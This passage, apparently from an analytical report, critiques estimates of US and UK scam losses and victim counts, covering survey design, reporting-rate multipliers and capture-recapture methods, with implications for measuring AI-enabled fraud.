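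The Federal Reserve deals with this problem by sampling rich households separately. One of its surveys combined 3,824 households picked at random with 438 from two much wealthier groups. Doing the same for scams would require a list of people likely to have lost large sums. Banks might be able to supply one, but it would leave out victims who didn't pay through a bank.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that no faith can be placed in the surveys they examined. That seems too harsh a verdict on Gallup's survey. Gallup discloses the median, the interval and the wording of the questions, as they rightly demand, and skewed losses do not affect its estimate of how many people were victims. The survey is good evidence that scams cost Americans tens of billions of dollars a year, but it is not precise enough to distinguish a total of $40 billion from one of $100 billion. If AI mainly helps scammers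 take more from a small number of people, a survey of this size would probably not detect the change.

### Forty million victims or three million

The FTC and BJS surveys covered roughly the same period, from 2016 to 2017. The FTC estimated that 40.0 million adults, or 15.9%, had been victims of at least one of 21 types of fraud, with a 95% interval of 36.0 million to 44.1 million. BJS had a much larger sample, about 51,200 people, and estimated 3.0 million victims, or 1.25% of adults, with an interval of 1.13% to 1.36%.

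The gap exists partly because the FTC counted things that BJS did not. Its total includes people who paid unauthorised bills, such as a charge for a ringtone they never ordered. BJS asked whether someone had "convinced you to pay, invest, or donate money", which doesn't describe a charge that simply appears on a bill. The FTC also counted 6.5 million people who bought a weight-loss product that promised easy results and then lost less than half the weight they expected. BJS would count such a purchase only if the buyer said the product never arrived or was a scam.

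These categories can't explain the whole gap. The FTC's four types of unauthorised billing had 16.2 million victims in total, counting each person once for every type they experienced. Even if none of those people or the 6.5 million weight-loss customers suffered any other fraud, removing them all would leave 17.3 million victims, nearly six times BJS's figure.

The gap between the two surveys also remains for similar types of fraud. In each row below, BJS's category is at least as broad as the FTC's, but its estimate is much lower.

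| FTC category | FTC victims | Closest BJS category | BJS victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for something that never arrived | 10.0 million | All product and service fraud | 2.0 million |
| Falsely told they owed the government money | 3.4 million | All false debts | 0.3 million |
| Fake prizes | 2.4 million | Fake prizes and grants | 0.3 million |
| Work-at-home schemes | 1.3 million | All employment fraud | 0.2 million |

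Survey estimates depend heavily on who counts as a victim. The FTC's 3.4 million people had all paid after someone contacted them to say they owed the government money or faced a court case. Some told the interviewer that they really had owed the money. Anderson kept them in because many had probably just believed the caller, but without them the estimate falls to 1.1 million. The estimate for advance-fee loans and credit cards is 0.2 million people if it includes only those who paid and never got the credit, and 1.7 million if it includes everyone who paid. BJS tested five definitions of fraud. The broadest gave 3.9 million victims and included people who got their money back. The narrowest gave 1.9 million and counted people who had bought a product or service only if they had tried to get their money back and saw no chance of success.

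Since even the broadest BJS definition gives fewer than 4 million, much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the interviewers asked. BJS put its questions at the end of a long interview about crime and began by describing tricks and lies. Someone who had paid for a jacket that never came might not think of it in that setting. The FTC asked about ordinary purchases and bills, and its researchers decided afterwards what counted as fraud. Non-response may also have contributed, because only about 12% of people responded to the FTC's survey, compared with 58% for BJS's. Both agencies checked whether non-response had distorted their results and found no evidence of a serious problem.

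BJS's definition is better suited to measuring uplift because it requires both deception and a loss of money. But its total of $3.2 billion is hard to believe as an estimate of all such losses. BJS capped the largest amounts to protect respondents' privacy, so the total leaves out part of the largest losses. Ten or fewer people in the sample had lost money to investment fraud, now the costliest type in the FBI's figures. The FTC survey did not cover investment fraud.

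BJS's $3.2 billion for 2017 and Gallup's $68 billion for 2025 come from surveys with different questions, interview methods and treatment of large losses, so the gap between them is not evidence that fraud grew 21-fold as AI spread. Measuring a trend requires repeating the same survey with the same questions.

### England and Wales, and a second US panel

The Crime Survey for England and Wales comes closer to that standard, with comparable fraud estimates since the year to March 2017. The number of incidents has risen over that time, to an estimated 4.5 million in the year to June 2026, up 11% from 4.1 million a year earlier.

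The increase came from bank and credit account fraud, which rose 13% to 2.8 million incidents. Gallup's definition leaves out most fraud of this kind. Of the 4.2 million incidents the ONS reported for the year to March 2025, about 3 million involved a loss, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those. Only about a fifth of incidents left the victim out of pocket. The survey is good evidence that fraud is rising, but it doesn't measure how much of the rise would have happened without AI.

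In the United States, the Understanding America Survey, a panel run by the University of Southern California, gives a much larger number of victims than Gallup. Bera reports that 33% of adults, or 87.5 million people, had experienced a fraud or scam in the previous year, and 28.3 million had experienced more than one. Unrefunded losses totaled $42.7 billion and averaged nearly $2,400. Dividing the total by the average gives about 18 million people, so the average presumably covers only those who lost money and did not get it all back. This smaller group is close in size to Gallup's 15 million victims, and the $42.7 billion total is within Gallup's interval.

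The two surveys therefore give fairly similar estimates of the money lost, although their headline numbers of victims differ by a factor of nearly six. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the Understanding America Survey combined fraud and scams in the same questions, which should raise its total, and subtracted refunds, which should lower it. Bera recommends that national surveys ask about fraud and scams separately.

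### What it would take to track AI scams

None of the fraud types covered by the two US government surveys of 2017 mention AI, and the ONS's headline fraud figures do not separate cases that involved it. Gallup, a private company, did ask about AI, and respondents thought that AI or a deepfake had played a part in 12% of scams. Victims may be wrong about this, but even if they were always right, AI scams would be too rare for a survey of ordinary size to track from year to year.

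Twelve percent of 5.8% is about 0.7% of adults, or 36 of Gallup's 5,173 respondents. Suppose the true rate rises from p₁ in one year to p₂ in the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each year is:

n = 1.4 × 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The 1.4 is Gallup's adjustment for the precision it loses through weighting.

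| Rise in the share of adults who lose money to AI scams | People needed each year |
|---|---|
| 10% (from 0.7% to 0.77%) | 330,000 |
| 25% (to 0.875%) | 56,000 |
| 50% (to 1.05%) | 16,000 |
| 100% (to 1.4%) | 4,700 |

A survey the size of Gallup's could reliably detect a doubling in AI scams, but not a much smaller rise. One the size of BJS's could come close to reliably detecting a 25% rise if AI scams were as common as Gallup's figures suggest. With BJS's stricter count of victims and the same 12% share, detecting that rise would require surveying about 260,000 people a year.

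Changes in losses are even harder to detect. Judging by the width of Gallup's interval, a survey would need about 190,000 people a year to detect a 25% rise in the total lost to all scams. To detect the same rise for AI scams alone, it would need about 1.6 million, if their losses are equally skewed. In the late 2000s, Florêncio and Herley similarly calculated that a survey would need more than a million people to measure phishing as accurately as BJS measured credit card fraud.

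Surveys are much better suited to measuring exposure, because scam attempts are so common. In Gallup's survey, 41% of adults said they encountered an attempted scam at least once a day. Surveying about 6,000 people a year would be enough to detect a rise from 41% to 44%. But respondents can only count attempts they recognise. If AI makes scam messages more convincing, people may report fewer attempts even while receiving more.

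## Scaling up reported losses

Gallup's estimate of total losses depends on about 300 victims, very few of whom had lost large sums. Complaint data contain many more large losses. In 2024, people aged 60 and over reported 5,125 losses of more than $100,000 to Consumer Sentinel, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025). Some analysts therefore start from reported losses and scale them up to allow for victims who never complained. The results vary widely, and the FTC's range for 2024 is $31 billion to $196 billion.

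### The multiplier

The calculation is a single division:

Estimated total = reported losses ÷ reporting rate

If 10% of the money lost appears in a record, the true total is ten times the reported one, so the multiplier is 10. Small errors in the assumed reporting rate matter most when the rate is low. Raising it from 2% to 3% cuts the estimate by a third, while raising it from 50% to 51% cuts it by about 2%. The multiplier also scales up mistakes in the record. With a multiplier of 10, one false claim of $1 million adds $10 million to the estimate.

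The reporting rate has to describe the same record that supplied the reported losses, at about the same time. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2025) found that complaints to the FTC rose by 28% when the agency made its complaint website easier to use. An analyst who kept the old rate would have mistaken those extra complaints for extra fraud. The rate also has to suit the kinds of fraud and the sizes of loss in the record, because victims report some losses much more often than others.

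Most studies measure the share of victims who report, but scaling up losses requires the share of the money. The two are related as follows:

Share of money reported = share of victims who report × (average loss of those who report ÷ average loss of all victims)

Suppose 10% of victims report, and their average loss is twice the average for all victims. Their reports then cover 20% of the money lost. The total number of victims is 10 times the number who report, but total losses are only 5 times reported losses.

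### The FTC's range for 2024

The FTC used different reporting rates for small and large losses. In its high estimate, Consumer Sentinel contains 2.0% of the money from losses under $1,000 and 6.7% of the money from larger ones:

$154 million ÷ 2.0% + $12.6 billion ÷ 6.7% = about $196 billion

For its low estimate, the FTC assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it, and left the other rates unchanged.

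| Size of loss | Reported | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Total | $12.7 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

The high estimate is about six times the low one, and the whole difference comes from the reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more. Only 13% of the people who reported a loss had lost that much, but they accounted for 93% of the money. Neither of the studies behind the FTC's calculation measured how often people report losses of that size. Other assumptions about this one rate give totals anywhere in between:

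| Assumed reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more | Estimated total for 2024 |
|---|---|
| 6.7% | $196 billion |
| 10% | $138 billion |
| 20% | $79 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion |
| 100% | $31 billion |

The FTC calls its low estimate very conservative, and it rests on the hard-to-believe assumption that every victim of a large scam complains. The high estimate is also doubtful, because it assumes that someone who lost $500,000 is no more likely to complain than someone who lost $2,000.

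### Where the rates come from

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, victims complained to someone other than family and friends, but only 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. Dividing all the losses reported in 2024 by 4.8% would give about $266 billion. The FTC cites the 4.8% rate but does not use it in its calculation, and notes that the frauds in these surveys were mostly small. In 2017, half of the victims who gave an amount had lost $100 or less, and three quarters had lost $250 or less.

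The 2.0% and 6.7% come from *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018), a study by an FTC economist. Raval had customer records from nine law enforcement cases, which listed the people affected whether or not they had complained. He compared how many people were affected with how many complaints Consumer Sentinel held about the same companies. This method doesn't depend on victims remembering whom they told.

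| What the case involved | Victims | Average loss | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | 12.3 million | $40–$90 | 0.35 |
| Payday loan applications | 2.0 million | $30–$40 | 0.70 |
| Dietary supplements | 681,000 | $90 | 0.95 |
| Computer security | 304,000 | $60 | 3.5 |
| Payday loan applications | 70,000 | $110 | 7.3 |
| Money transfers for impostor scams | 2,600 | $500 | 109.4 |
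| Business opportunity | 11,400 | $2,200 | 28.3 |
| Business coaching | 6,700 | $1,600–$8,000 | 28.8 |
| Business opportunity | 1,800 | $2,800 | 143.8 |

The FTC's 2.0% matches the unweighted average of the first six cases, and its 6.7% matches the average of the last three. Both averages are sensitive to individual cases. Without the impostor case, the first would fall to 0.26%, and the estimate for losses under $1,000 would rise from $7.7 billion to $60 billion. Pooling the victims in all six cases, which gives larger cases more weight, produces a rate of 0.05%. Losses under $1,000 would then total about $290 billion, or more than $1,000 for every adult in the country, which is not credible. The 6.7% depends on three companies whose individual rates would put losses of $1,000 or more anywhere from $88 billion to $445 billion.

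Raval included only cases with at least 150 complaints, to have enough data to analyse. This probably makes the rates too high. The last company in the table had 1,801 victims, so it needed complaints for at least 8% of them to qualify. A fraud of the same size with a 3% complaint rate would have been left out. Overstated rates would make the FTC's totals too low.

For the largest losses, the error is probably in the opposite direction. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and people who lose that much have more reason to complain. The three costly cases also involved business opportunities or coaching rather than romance scams or fake cryptocurrency platforms. Researchers could measure the complaint rate for such losses by repeating Raval's comparison with a victim list seized from a large investment scam. They would need to search complaints by more than the company's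 name, since victims may know only an invented name.

Raval mainly studied who complains. He found that among people affected by the same fraud, the complaint rate fell by 61% as the share of black residents in an area rose from 0% to 100%, and by 43% as the share of Hispanic residents did. Not knowing where to complain did not seem to explain this, because the gap remained in cases where people had lost thousands of dollars and had good reason to find out. He calculated that complaints from majority-black areas should count about twice as much as those from a typical area. In 2015, heavily black areas had only slightly more complaints per person than areas with few black residents, but after this correction they had more than three times as many victims per person. A single national multiplier would miss this difference because it would scale up every area's complaints equally.

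### A multiplier of 7.1 for everything

*The Scam Economy* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, applies one reporting rate to all internet crime. The rate comes from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' 2017 survey, which found that 14% of fraud victims told the police. The report multiplies the $20.9 billion in losses reported to IC3 for 2025 by about 7.1 (1 divided by 0.14), for an estimate of $148.2 billion.

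Reporting fraud to the police is different from filing a complaint with IC3, however. *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023) breaks down the same survey's answers by agency. About 13.8% of victims said they had told a law enforcement agency, but only 3.1% had told the FTC and 1.9% had told IC3. Using the IC3 rate would raise the multiplier from 7.1 to about 53 and the total for 2025 to $1.1 trillion, or 16 times Gallup's estimate.

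That figure is absurd, perhaps partly because the survey is a poor guide to complaints at any one agency. Its answers imply that about 58,000 victims complained to IC3 in 2017, but IC3 recorded about 231,000 complaints in similar categories that year. Some of those came from people who had lost nothing or had complained more than once. The survey also implied 169,000 complaints to the Better Business Bureau, but the bureau's scam database had only 31,000. Langton and colleagues suggest that some victims may have confused the bureau with another agency.

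Another problem, which the Consumer Federation of America acknowledges, is that the 14% counts incidents rather than dollars. The federation says no established national estimate reliably measures the difference. But Morgan, whose report is the source of the 14%, also published losses separately for victims who told the police and victims who did not. Those who told the police lost $3,440 on average, and the others lost $700. Victims who told the police accounted for $1.46 billion of the $3.25 billion total, or 45%.

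| Type of fraud | Victims who told police | Their share of the money | Multiplier for victims | Multiplier for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance and false friends or relatives | 37% | 71% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| False debts | 31% | 34% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Prizes and grants | 17% | 44% | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Products and services | 10% | 41% | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| All fraud in the survey | 14% | 45% | 7.1 | 2.2 |

With the money multiplier for all fraud, the estimate for 2025 would be about $47 billion instead of $148 billion. That figure isn't reliable either, because it still applies the police reporting rate to IC3 complaints, which probably makes it too low. The $148 billion estimate has the same problem, but it also uses a rate for victims instead of money, which makes it too high. These two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

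The table also shows why the multiplier shouldn't be the same for every type of fraud. The Consumer Federation of America nevertheless applies 7.1 to every type, turning $8.6 billion in reported investment losses into $61.4 billion and $3.0 billion in business email compromise into $21.6 billion. The 2017 survey found too few victims of investment fraud to publish a reporting rate for them, and it did not cover businesses at all. More than half of the $148.2 billion therefore comes from two types of fraud with no reporting rate in the survey.

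The Consumer Federation of America describes its estimates as a floor because some studies have found reporting rates of only 4% or 5%. In 2018 IC3's director estimated that 10% to 12% of victims complain to it. But the federation also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 26% of adults who had lost money to an online scam or attack told law enforcement. Using that rate would reduce the estimate for 2025 to $80 billion. The federation gives the Pew result less weight because it covers only people who lost money, but the 14% rate also covers only people who lost money.

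Two other estimates it cites in support are also weak evidence. One is an earlier FTC estimate of $137.4 billion for 2022, which relies on the same kind of scaling up. The other is based on a survey by IPX1031, a company that handles property exchanges, which implies losses of $128 billion. In that survey, 30% of adults said they had been scammed in the past year, five times the share in Gallup's survey.

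### Reporting by size of loss

Gallup's survey is a more recent example of how a reporting rate for victims can mislead when applied to losses. It found that 13% of victims reported to a federal body, which implies 7.7 times as many scams as reports. Multiplying the $15.9 billion in losses reported in Consumer Sentinel for 2025 by 7.7 would give about $122 billion. But Gallup's own estimate of the money lost is $68 billion, about 4.3 times the Sentinel total.

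Much of this difference could arise because the reporting rate rises with the size of the loss, from 3% in Gallup's lowest-loss group to 11% in the middle one and 20% in the highest. Suppose there are 100 victims, divided among these groups roughly as in Gallup's survey. The average losses in the table are invented, but they give an overall average close to the one Gallup found.

| Size of loss | Victims | Average loss | Victims who report | Money lost | Money reported |
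|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $125 | 25 | $60 | 0.75 | $1,500 | $45 |
| $125 to $1,999 | 50 | $600 | 5.5 | $30,000 | $3,300 |
| $2,000 or more | 25 | $21,000 | 5 | $525,000 | $105,000 |
| Total | 100 | $5,565 | 11.25 | $556,500 | $108,345 |

About 11% of these victims report, so the multiplier for victims is 8.9. Their reports cover 19% of the money lost, so the multiplier for losses is 5.1. If people who lost $100,000 report more often than people who lost $2,000, the multiplier for losses would be even lower.

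Gallup's figures allow only a rough test of this explanation. The 95% interval for its total runs from about two to seven times the Sentinel figure. Sentinel also includes complaints from state agencies and the Better Business Bureau, which Gallup's 13% does not count.

Even so, Gallup's 20% is probably a better guess at the reporting rate for large losses than either of the FTC's assumptions. Using it for losses of $10,000 or more gives a total of $79 billion for 2024. The 20% comes from only about 120 scams, so the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%, which would put the total between $62 billion and $118 billion. The total seems more likely to be in the lower half of that range, because Gallup's top group includes losses as small as $2,000, and people who lost more than $10,000 probably report more often. Counting complaints that reached Sentinel through other bodies would also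 raise the rate and lower the total.

### Is a rough correction better than none?

The Consumer Federation of America argues that researchers in other fields with little direct data, such as the economics of cybercrime, also rely on openly stated assumptions. It adds that governments will spend too little on the problem if official figures are too low. Another argument is that quoting the reported total as the true one amounts to using a multiplier of 1, which would be correct only if every victim reported, and every survey shows that some don't.

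If Gallup's $68 billion is right, the $20.9 billion reported to IC3 is too low by a factor of 3.3, and the federation's corrected figure of $148.2 billion is too high by a factor of 2.2. The correction reduces the proportional error but increases the error in dollars, from $47 billion to $80 billion. The comparison is loose because IC3 covers more than scams against individuals.

A rough multiplier is therefore good enough to show that Americans lose several times what they report, but it adds nothing to comparisons between years or types of fraud. The federation's estimate rose by 25.8% from 2024 to 2025 only because the losses reported to IC3 rose by 25.8%, and it takes its ranking of fraud types from IC3. The federation asks the FTC and FBI to publish separate reporting rates for each type of scam, state and demographic group, and to estimate unreported losses as well as incidents.

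This uncertainty carries over to estimates of what AI adds. If AI caused 4% of all losses, as in the earlier example, the FTC's range for 2024 would imply AI-caused losses of $1.3 billion to $7.8 billion.

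## Estimating unseen victims from overlapping lists

Estimating total losses from reported losses requires a reporting rate, and the available rates come from surveys or a few court cases. Capture-recapture, also called multiple systems estimation, derives the rate from the records instead. If two organisations each keep a list of fraud victims, the number of people on both lists helps estimate how many are on neither. Biologists use the method to count fish, and other researchers have used it to estimate numbers of drug users, homeless people and war deaths. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea back to a 1661 estimate of London's population, and disputes about its assumptions back nearly two centuries.

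### The two-list formula

*The Challenge of Counting Victims of Human Trafficking*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, explains the method using the example of fish in a pond. A researcher catches 100 fish, tags them and puts them back. A later catch of 100 includes 20 tagged fish, or one in five. If tagged and untagged fish are equally easy to catch, about one in five fish in the pond has a tag. There are 100 tagged fish, so the pond holds about 500.

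For fraud, let N be the unknown number of victims. A bank has n₁ of them on its list, the police have n₂ on theirs, and m people are on both. The bank's list covers n₁/N of all victims and m/n₂ of the victims known to the police. If victims known to the police are no more and no less likely than others to be on the bank's list, these two shares are equal:

m/n₂ = n₁/N

Solving for N gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

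This is another multiplier. The share m/n₂ is an estimate of the bank's reporting rate, and dividing n₁ by it scales the bank's list up to all victims. (Raval's study of complaint rates also matched two lists, but one of his already contained all the victims.)

*Estimating the dark figure of human trafficking and slavery victimisation in Australia* (Lyneham, Dowling and Bricknell, 2019) lists four assumptions behind the formula. The table gives examples of how each could fail for fraud.

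| Assumption | How it could fail | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The population is closed | The lists cover different periods | Too high |
| Matching is correct | A misspelt name hides a match | Too high |
| | Two people with the same name look like one | Too low |
| The lists are independent | The bank tells victims to go to the police | Too low |
| | Victims who get a refund from the bank don't bother with the police | Too high |
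| Everyone has an equal chance of being listed | People with large losses are more likely to be on both lists | Too low |
| | One list attracts large losses and the other small ones | Too high |

All these errors change the number of matches between the lists, and the estimate rises when there are too few matches and falls when there are too many. If researchers miss 20% of the true matches, the estimate is 25% too high. If one list runs from January to December and the other from July to the following June, roughly half the matches disappear, and the formula gives about twice the number of victims in a year.

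### Federal reports in Gallup's survey

Researchers can rarely check a capture-recapture estimate because they don't know the true total. Gallup's survey allows a check, since it includes scams that nobody reported. Victims reported 10% of scams to the FTC, 7% to federal law enforcement and 13% to at least one of the two. The overlap must therefore be 10 + 7 − 13 = 4%. For every 100 scams, the formula gives:

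10 × 7 / 4 = 17.5

An analyst with only the two federal lists would know about 13 scams and estimate that there were 4.5 more, when there were actually 87 more.

The formula fails so badly because victims who report to one agency are more likely to report to another. Four of the 10 victims who told the FTC also told federal law enforcement, compared with only three of the other 90. If the two kinds of report were independent, 0.7% of victims would have made both, and the formula would give the correct answer of 100.

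These percentages are rough, and rounding alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 14 to 25. Gallup collected details of 472 scams, so the 4% overlap represents about 19, and only 59 respondents described a scam that reached either the FTC or federal law enforcement. But if reports to the two were independent, about three scams would overlap, which is too far from 19 to be explained by chance.

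The size of the dependence can be expressed as a ratio. Among victims who told the FTC, the odds of also telling federal law enforcement were 4 to 6. Among the others they were 3 to 87, about 19 times lower. Given this ratio, the number of unseen cases is:

Unseen = dependence ratio × (first list only × second list only) ÷ both lists

If the ratio is 1, meaning the lists are independent, this gives 6 × 3 ÷ 4 = 4.5 unseen scams. If the ratio is about 19, it gives 87. But the ratio depends on the number of people on neither list, so an analyst can't calculate it from the lists alone.

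Government records would probably overlap even more than these survey answers, because the FBI also passes IC3 complaints to Consumer Sentinel, while Gallup asked only what victims themselves had done. If every IC3 complaint were in Sentinel, m would equal the size of IC3's list, and the formula's estimate of all victims would equal the number of people in Sentinel, implying that no victims were missing.

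### Large losses, small losses and silence

Two lists can give a misleading estimate even if reporting to one doesn't change a victim's chance of reporting to the other. Suppose 2,000 people suffer large losses and 8,000 suffer small ones. Of the large-loss victims, 50% are on the first list and 30% are on the second. Of the small-loss victims, 20% are on the first and 3% are on the second. Within each group, the two lists are independent.

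| Victims | True number | First list | Second list | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large losses | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Small losses | 8,000 | 1,600 | 240 | 48 | 8,000 |
| Everyone together | 10,000 | 2,600 | 840 | 348 | 6,280 |

Pooling the groups gives an estimate of about 6,280, which is 37% too low. Estimating each group separately and adding the results gives the correct total of 10,000.

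The pooled estimate is too low because large-loss victims dominate both lists. Let a be a victim's chance of being on the first list and b the chance of being on the second. With enough data, the formula gives approximately:

Estimate ≈ N × (average a × average b) ÷ average of a × b

Here the average chances are 26% and 8.4%, while the average of the product is 3.48%, so the estimate is 63% of the true number. If a were the same for everyone, it would cancel, and the estimate would be correct however much b varied. Only one of the lists therefore needs to reach all victims equally, as Chance also points out.

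An analyst who underestimates the number of victims can still overestimate their total losses. Suppose large losses average $20,000 and small ones $500, for a true total of $44 million. The 3,092 people on at least one list lost about $8,700 on average, because people with large losses are more likely to be listed. Multiplying that average by the estimated 6,280 victims gives about $55 million, which is 24% too high even though the estimated number of victims is 37% too low.

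If another 4,000 victims tell nobody, the true total rises to 14,000, but the lists don't change and the separate estimates still add up to 10,000. The estimates would be the same with four million silent victims. Capture-recapture can only estimate how many unlisted victims had some chance of being on a list, and victims who tell nobody have none.

Victims in Gallup's survey did not report 21% of scams to any institution. Some of these victims might have reported in slightly different circumstances, and the method can in principle account for them, but not for those too ashamed ever to report or for people who haven't noticed the scam.

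### Three or more lists

A third list lets researchers measure some of the dependence between the other two. If the first two lists of victims come from a bank and the police, for example, the third could come from a complaint website.

| | Told police | Did not tell police |
|---|---|---|
| Filed a complaint, told bank | 20 | 50 |
| Filed a complaint, did not tell bank | 10 | 100 |
| No complaint, told bank | 40 | 500 |
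| No complaint, did not tell bank | 60 | Unknown |

The three lists contain 780 different people. Applying the two-list formula to each pair gives estimated totals of about 1,320, 1,570 and 780. The lowest estimate would mean that nobody is missing from the lists.

But among people who filed a complaint, those who told the police were more likely to have told the bank. Their odds of having told the bank were 20 to 10, four times the odds of 50 to 100 among those who didn't tell the police. If the odds ratio is also four among people who filed no complaint, then 3,000 victims must have reported to none of the three, and the total number of victims is 3,780.

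Researchers usually do this calculation with a log-linear model, which breaks down the logarithm of each count into a sum:

log(expected count) = base + bank + police + complaint + bank–police + bank–complaint + police–complaint + bank–police–complaint

Each term applies only to people on all the lists it names. The base is the logarithm of the number of people on no list, which is the number researchers want to estimate. The single-list terms account for differences in list size, and the pair terms account for dependence between two lists. The last term, the highest-order interaction, lets the dependence between the bank and police lists differ between people who filed a complaint and people who didn't.

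The full model has eight terms, but there are only seven known counts, so the researchers have to fix one term. They normally set the last one to zero, which assumes that the ratio of four holds for everyone. They can't test this assumption with the data. The unknown number is 1,500 if the true ratio among people who filed no complaint is two, and 6,000 if it is eight, and both fit the seven known counts perfectly. Adding more lists doesn't remove the problem, because five lists give 31 known counts but the full model then has 32 terms.

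Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every estimate from overlapping lists needs an assumption linking the people on the lists to those on none, and that models that fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. They argue that researchers should state the assumption, justify it for the data at hand, and publish no estimate if no assumption is plausible.

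The usual alternative is to split victims by characteristics such as age or loss size and assume that the lists are independent within each group. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) compares the two approaches. Independence within groups is the stricter assumption, but people can discuss whether it is reasonable. Assuming no highest-order interaction allows more complicated dependence between lists, but this assumption is hard to interpret with more than three lists.

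A third approach, the latent class model, assumes that victims belong to a few hidden types and that the lists are independent within each type. This could suit fraud if some people report everything and others almost nothing. But according to Binette and Steorts, the data determine the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as types, so a model with four lists could have at most two types.

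### Phishing sites and ransomware

*Fishing for phishes* (Weaver and Collins, 2007) applied capture-recapture to cybercrime by comparing two reports of phishing sites over 80 days. Phishers use many web addresses to avoid detection, so the researchers grouped sites that behaved alike into scams. They also counted netblocks (groups of 256 neighbouring internet addresses). The two reports together captured about 40% of the scams but 80% of the netblocks. Estimating the total would therefore mean multiplying the observed count by 2.5 for scams but only 1.25 for netblocks. A study of AI fraud would similarly have to choose whether to count victims, payments or criminal operations.

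Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, studied attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. They used 434 police reports, 69 cases from a leading firm that helps companies recover from attacks, and 61 entries from leak sites, where ransomware gangs publish data from victims who refuse to pay. After matching cases by company name, size and date, they counted 477 separate attacks.

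The lists were clearly dependent. The recovery firm had handled 11 attacks on large companies, and the police knew about 10 of them. With 48 large companies on the police list, the two-list formula gives 48 × 11 / 10, or about 53 attacks, which is fewer than the 57 already on the three lists.

Meurs and colleagues therefore used log-linear models that included company size. Their preferred model allows for dependence between the police and the recovery firm. It treats the police and the leak sites as independent among companies of the same size that did, or did not, use the firm. They report 81 unseen attacks on large companies in addition to the 57 known ones, and 131 on medium-sized companies in addition to 88. On these figures, about 41% and 40% of attacks were on at least one list. (The abstract describes these as the shares reported to the police, but the police alone knew of fewer.)

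These estimates appear to count the known attacks twice, because the model's totals of 81 and 131 already include the attacks on the lists. Another of the paper's models is simple enough to check by hand. It assumes that, among companies of the same size, being on the police list is unrelated to being on the other two. The recovery firm and leak sites had 27 large companies between them, and the police knew of 18 of these, or two thirds. If the police also knew of two thirds of the attacks on large companies that were on neither of those lists, the 30 attacks known only to them imply 15 that nobody recorded. Adding these 15 to the 57 recorded attacks gives 72, which is the paper's figure for this model.

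Fitting the preferred model to the published counts gives only about 24 unseen attacks on large companies and 43 on medium-sized ones. The lists would then contain about 70% of the attacks, not 40%.

The correction makes the results harder to reconcile with a Statistics Netherlands survey, in which an average of 3.2% of large companies and 1.9% of medium-sized ones reported a ransomware attack each year. The corrected estimates imply about 0.8% and 0.3% a year. Meurs and colleagues concluded that the two sources agreed closely, but their intervals appear to cover the risk over four years, while the survey's figures cover one. They suggest that the survey may include failed attacks and companies affected only through a supplier. Companies that paid the ransom and told nobody would also produce such a gap.

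The estimates also depend on the choice of model. Adding dependence between the police and leak-site lists roughly doubles the estimates for large and medium-sized companies, to 169 and 274 attacks respectively. Two standard criteria for comparing models give opposite answers on whether to add it. Meurs and colleagues attribute the instability to the data for small companies, and the original estimates return when they leave those companies out. The six models' estimates for small companies range from 751 to 11,978 attacks. Only 12 of the 332 known attacks on small companies were on more than one list, which leaves little overlap from which to estimate the total. Consumer fraud data may well have the same problem, since most victims lose modest sums and few report to several places.

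### The dispute over human trafficking estimates

Researchers have argued most about capture-recapture in studies of human trafficking, where victims are hidden and several organisations keep lists. In 2014 the UK government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013. Bernard Silverman calculated it using lists from the police, local authorities, charities, other government bodies and the public. The lists contained 2,744 people, 221 of whom were on more than one list.

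*On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) criticised how the researchers had chosen their model. The researchers had first assumed that the lists were independent, then added dependence between pairs one at a time, stopping when the next addition was not statistically significant. The resulting interval did not account for this search. When Whitehead and colleagues included dependence between all ten pairs, the estimate hardly changed but the interval became more than four times as wide.

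| Model | Estimated victims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen step by step | 11,313 | 9,889 to 13,063 |
| All ten pairs | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Some three-way dependence allowed | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |

In tests on 10,000 artificial datasets, each with 8,432 unseen victims, the step-by-step method gave an average estimate of 12,193, and only 39% of its 95% intervals contained the true number. Including all ten pairs gave an average estimate of 8,807, and 94% of the intervals contained the true number.

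That solution still assumes no three-way dependence among the lists. The last row of the table comes from a model that allows some, which halves the estimate. In another set of artificial data, with three-way dependence and only 648 unseen victims, the step-by-step method estimated 12,782 on average, and none of its intervals contained the true number. Including all ten pairs of lists did little better.

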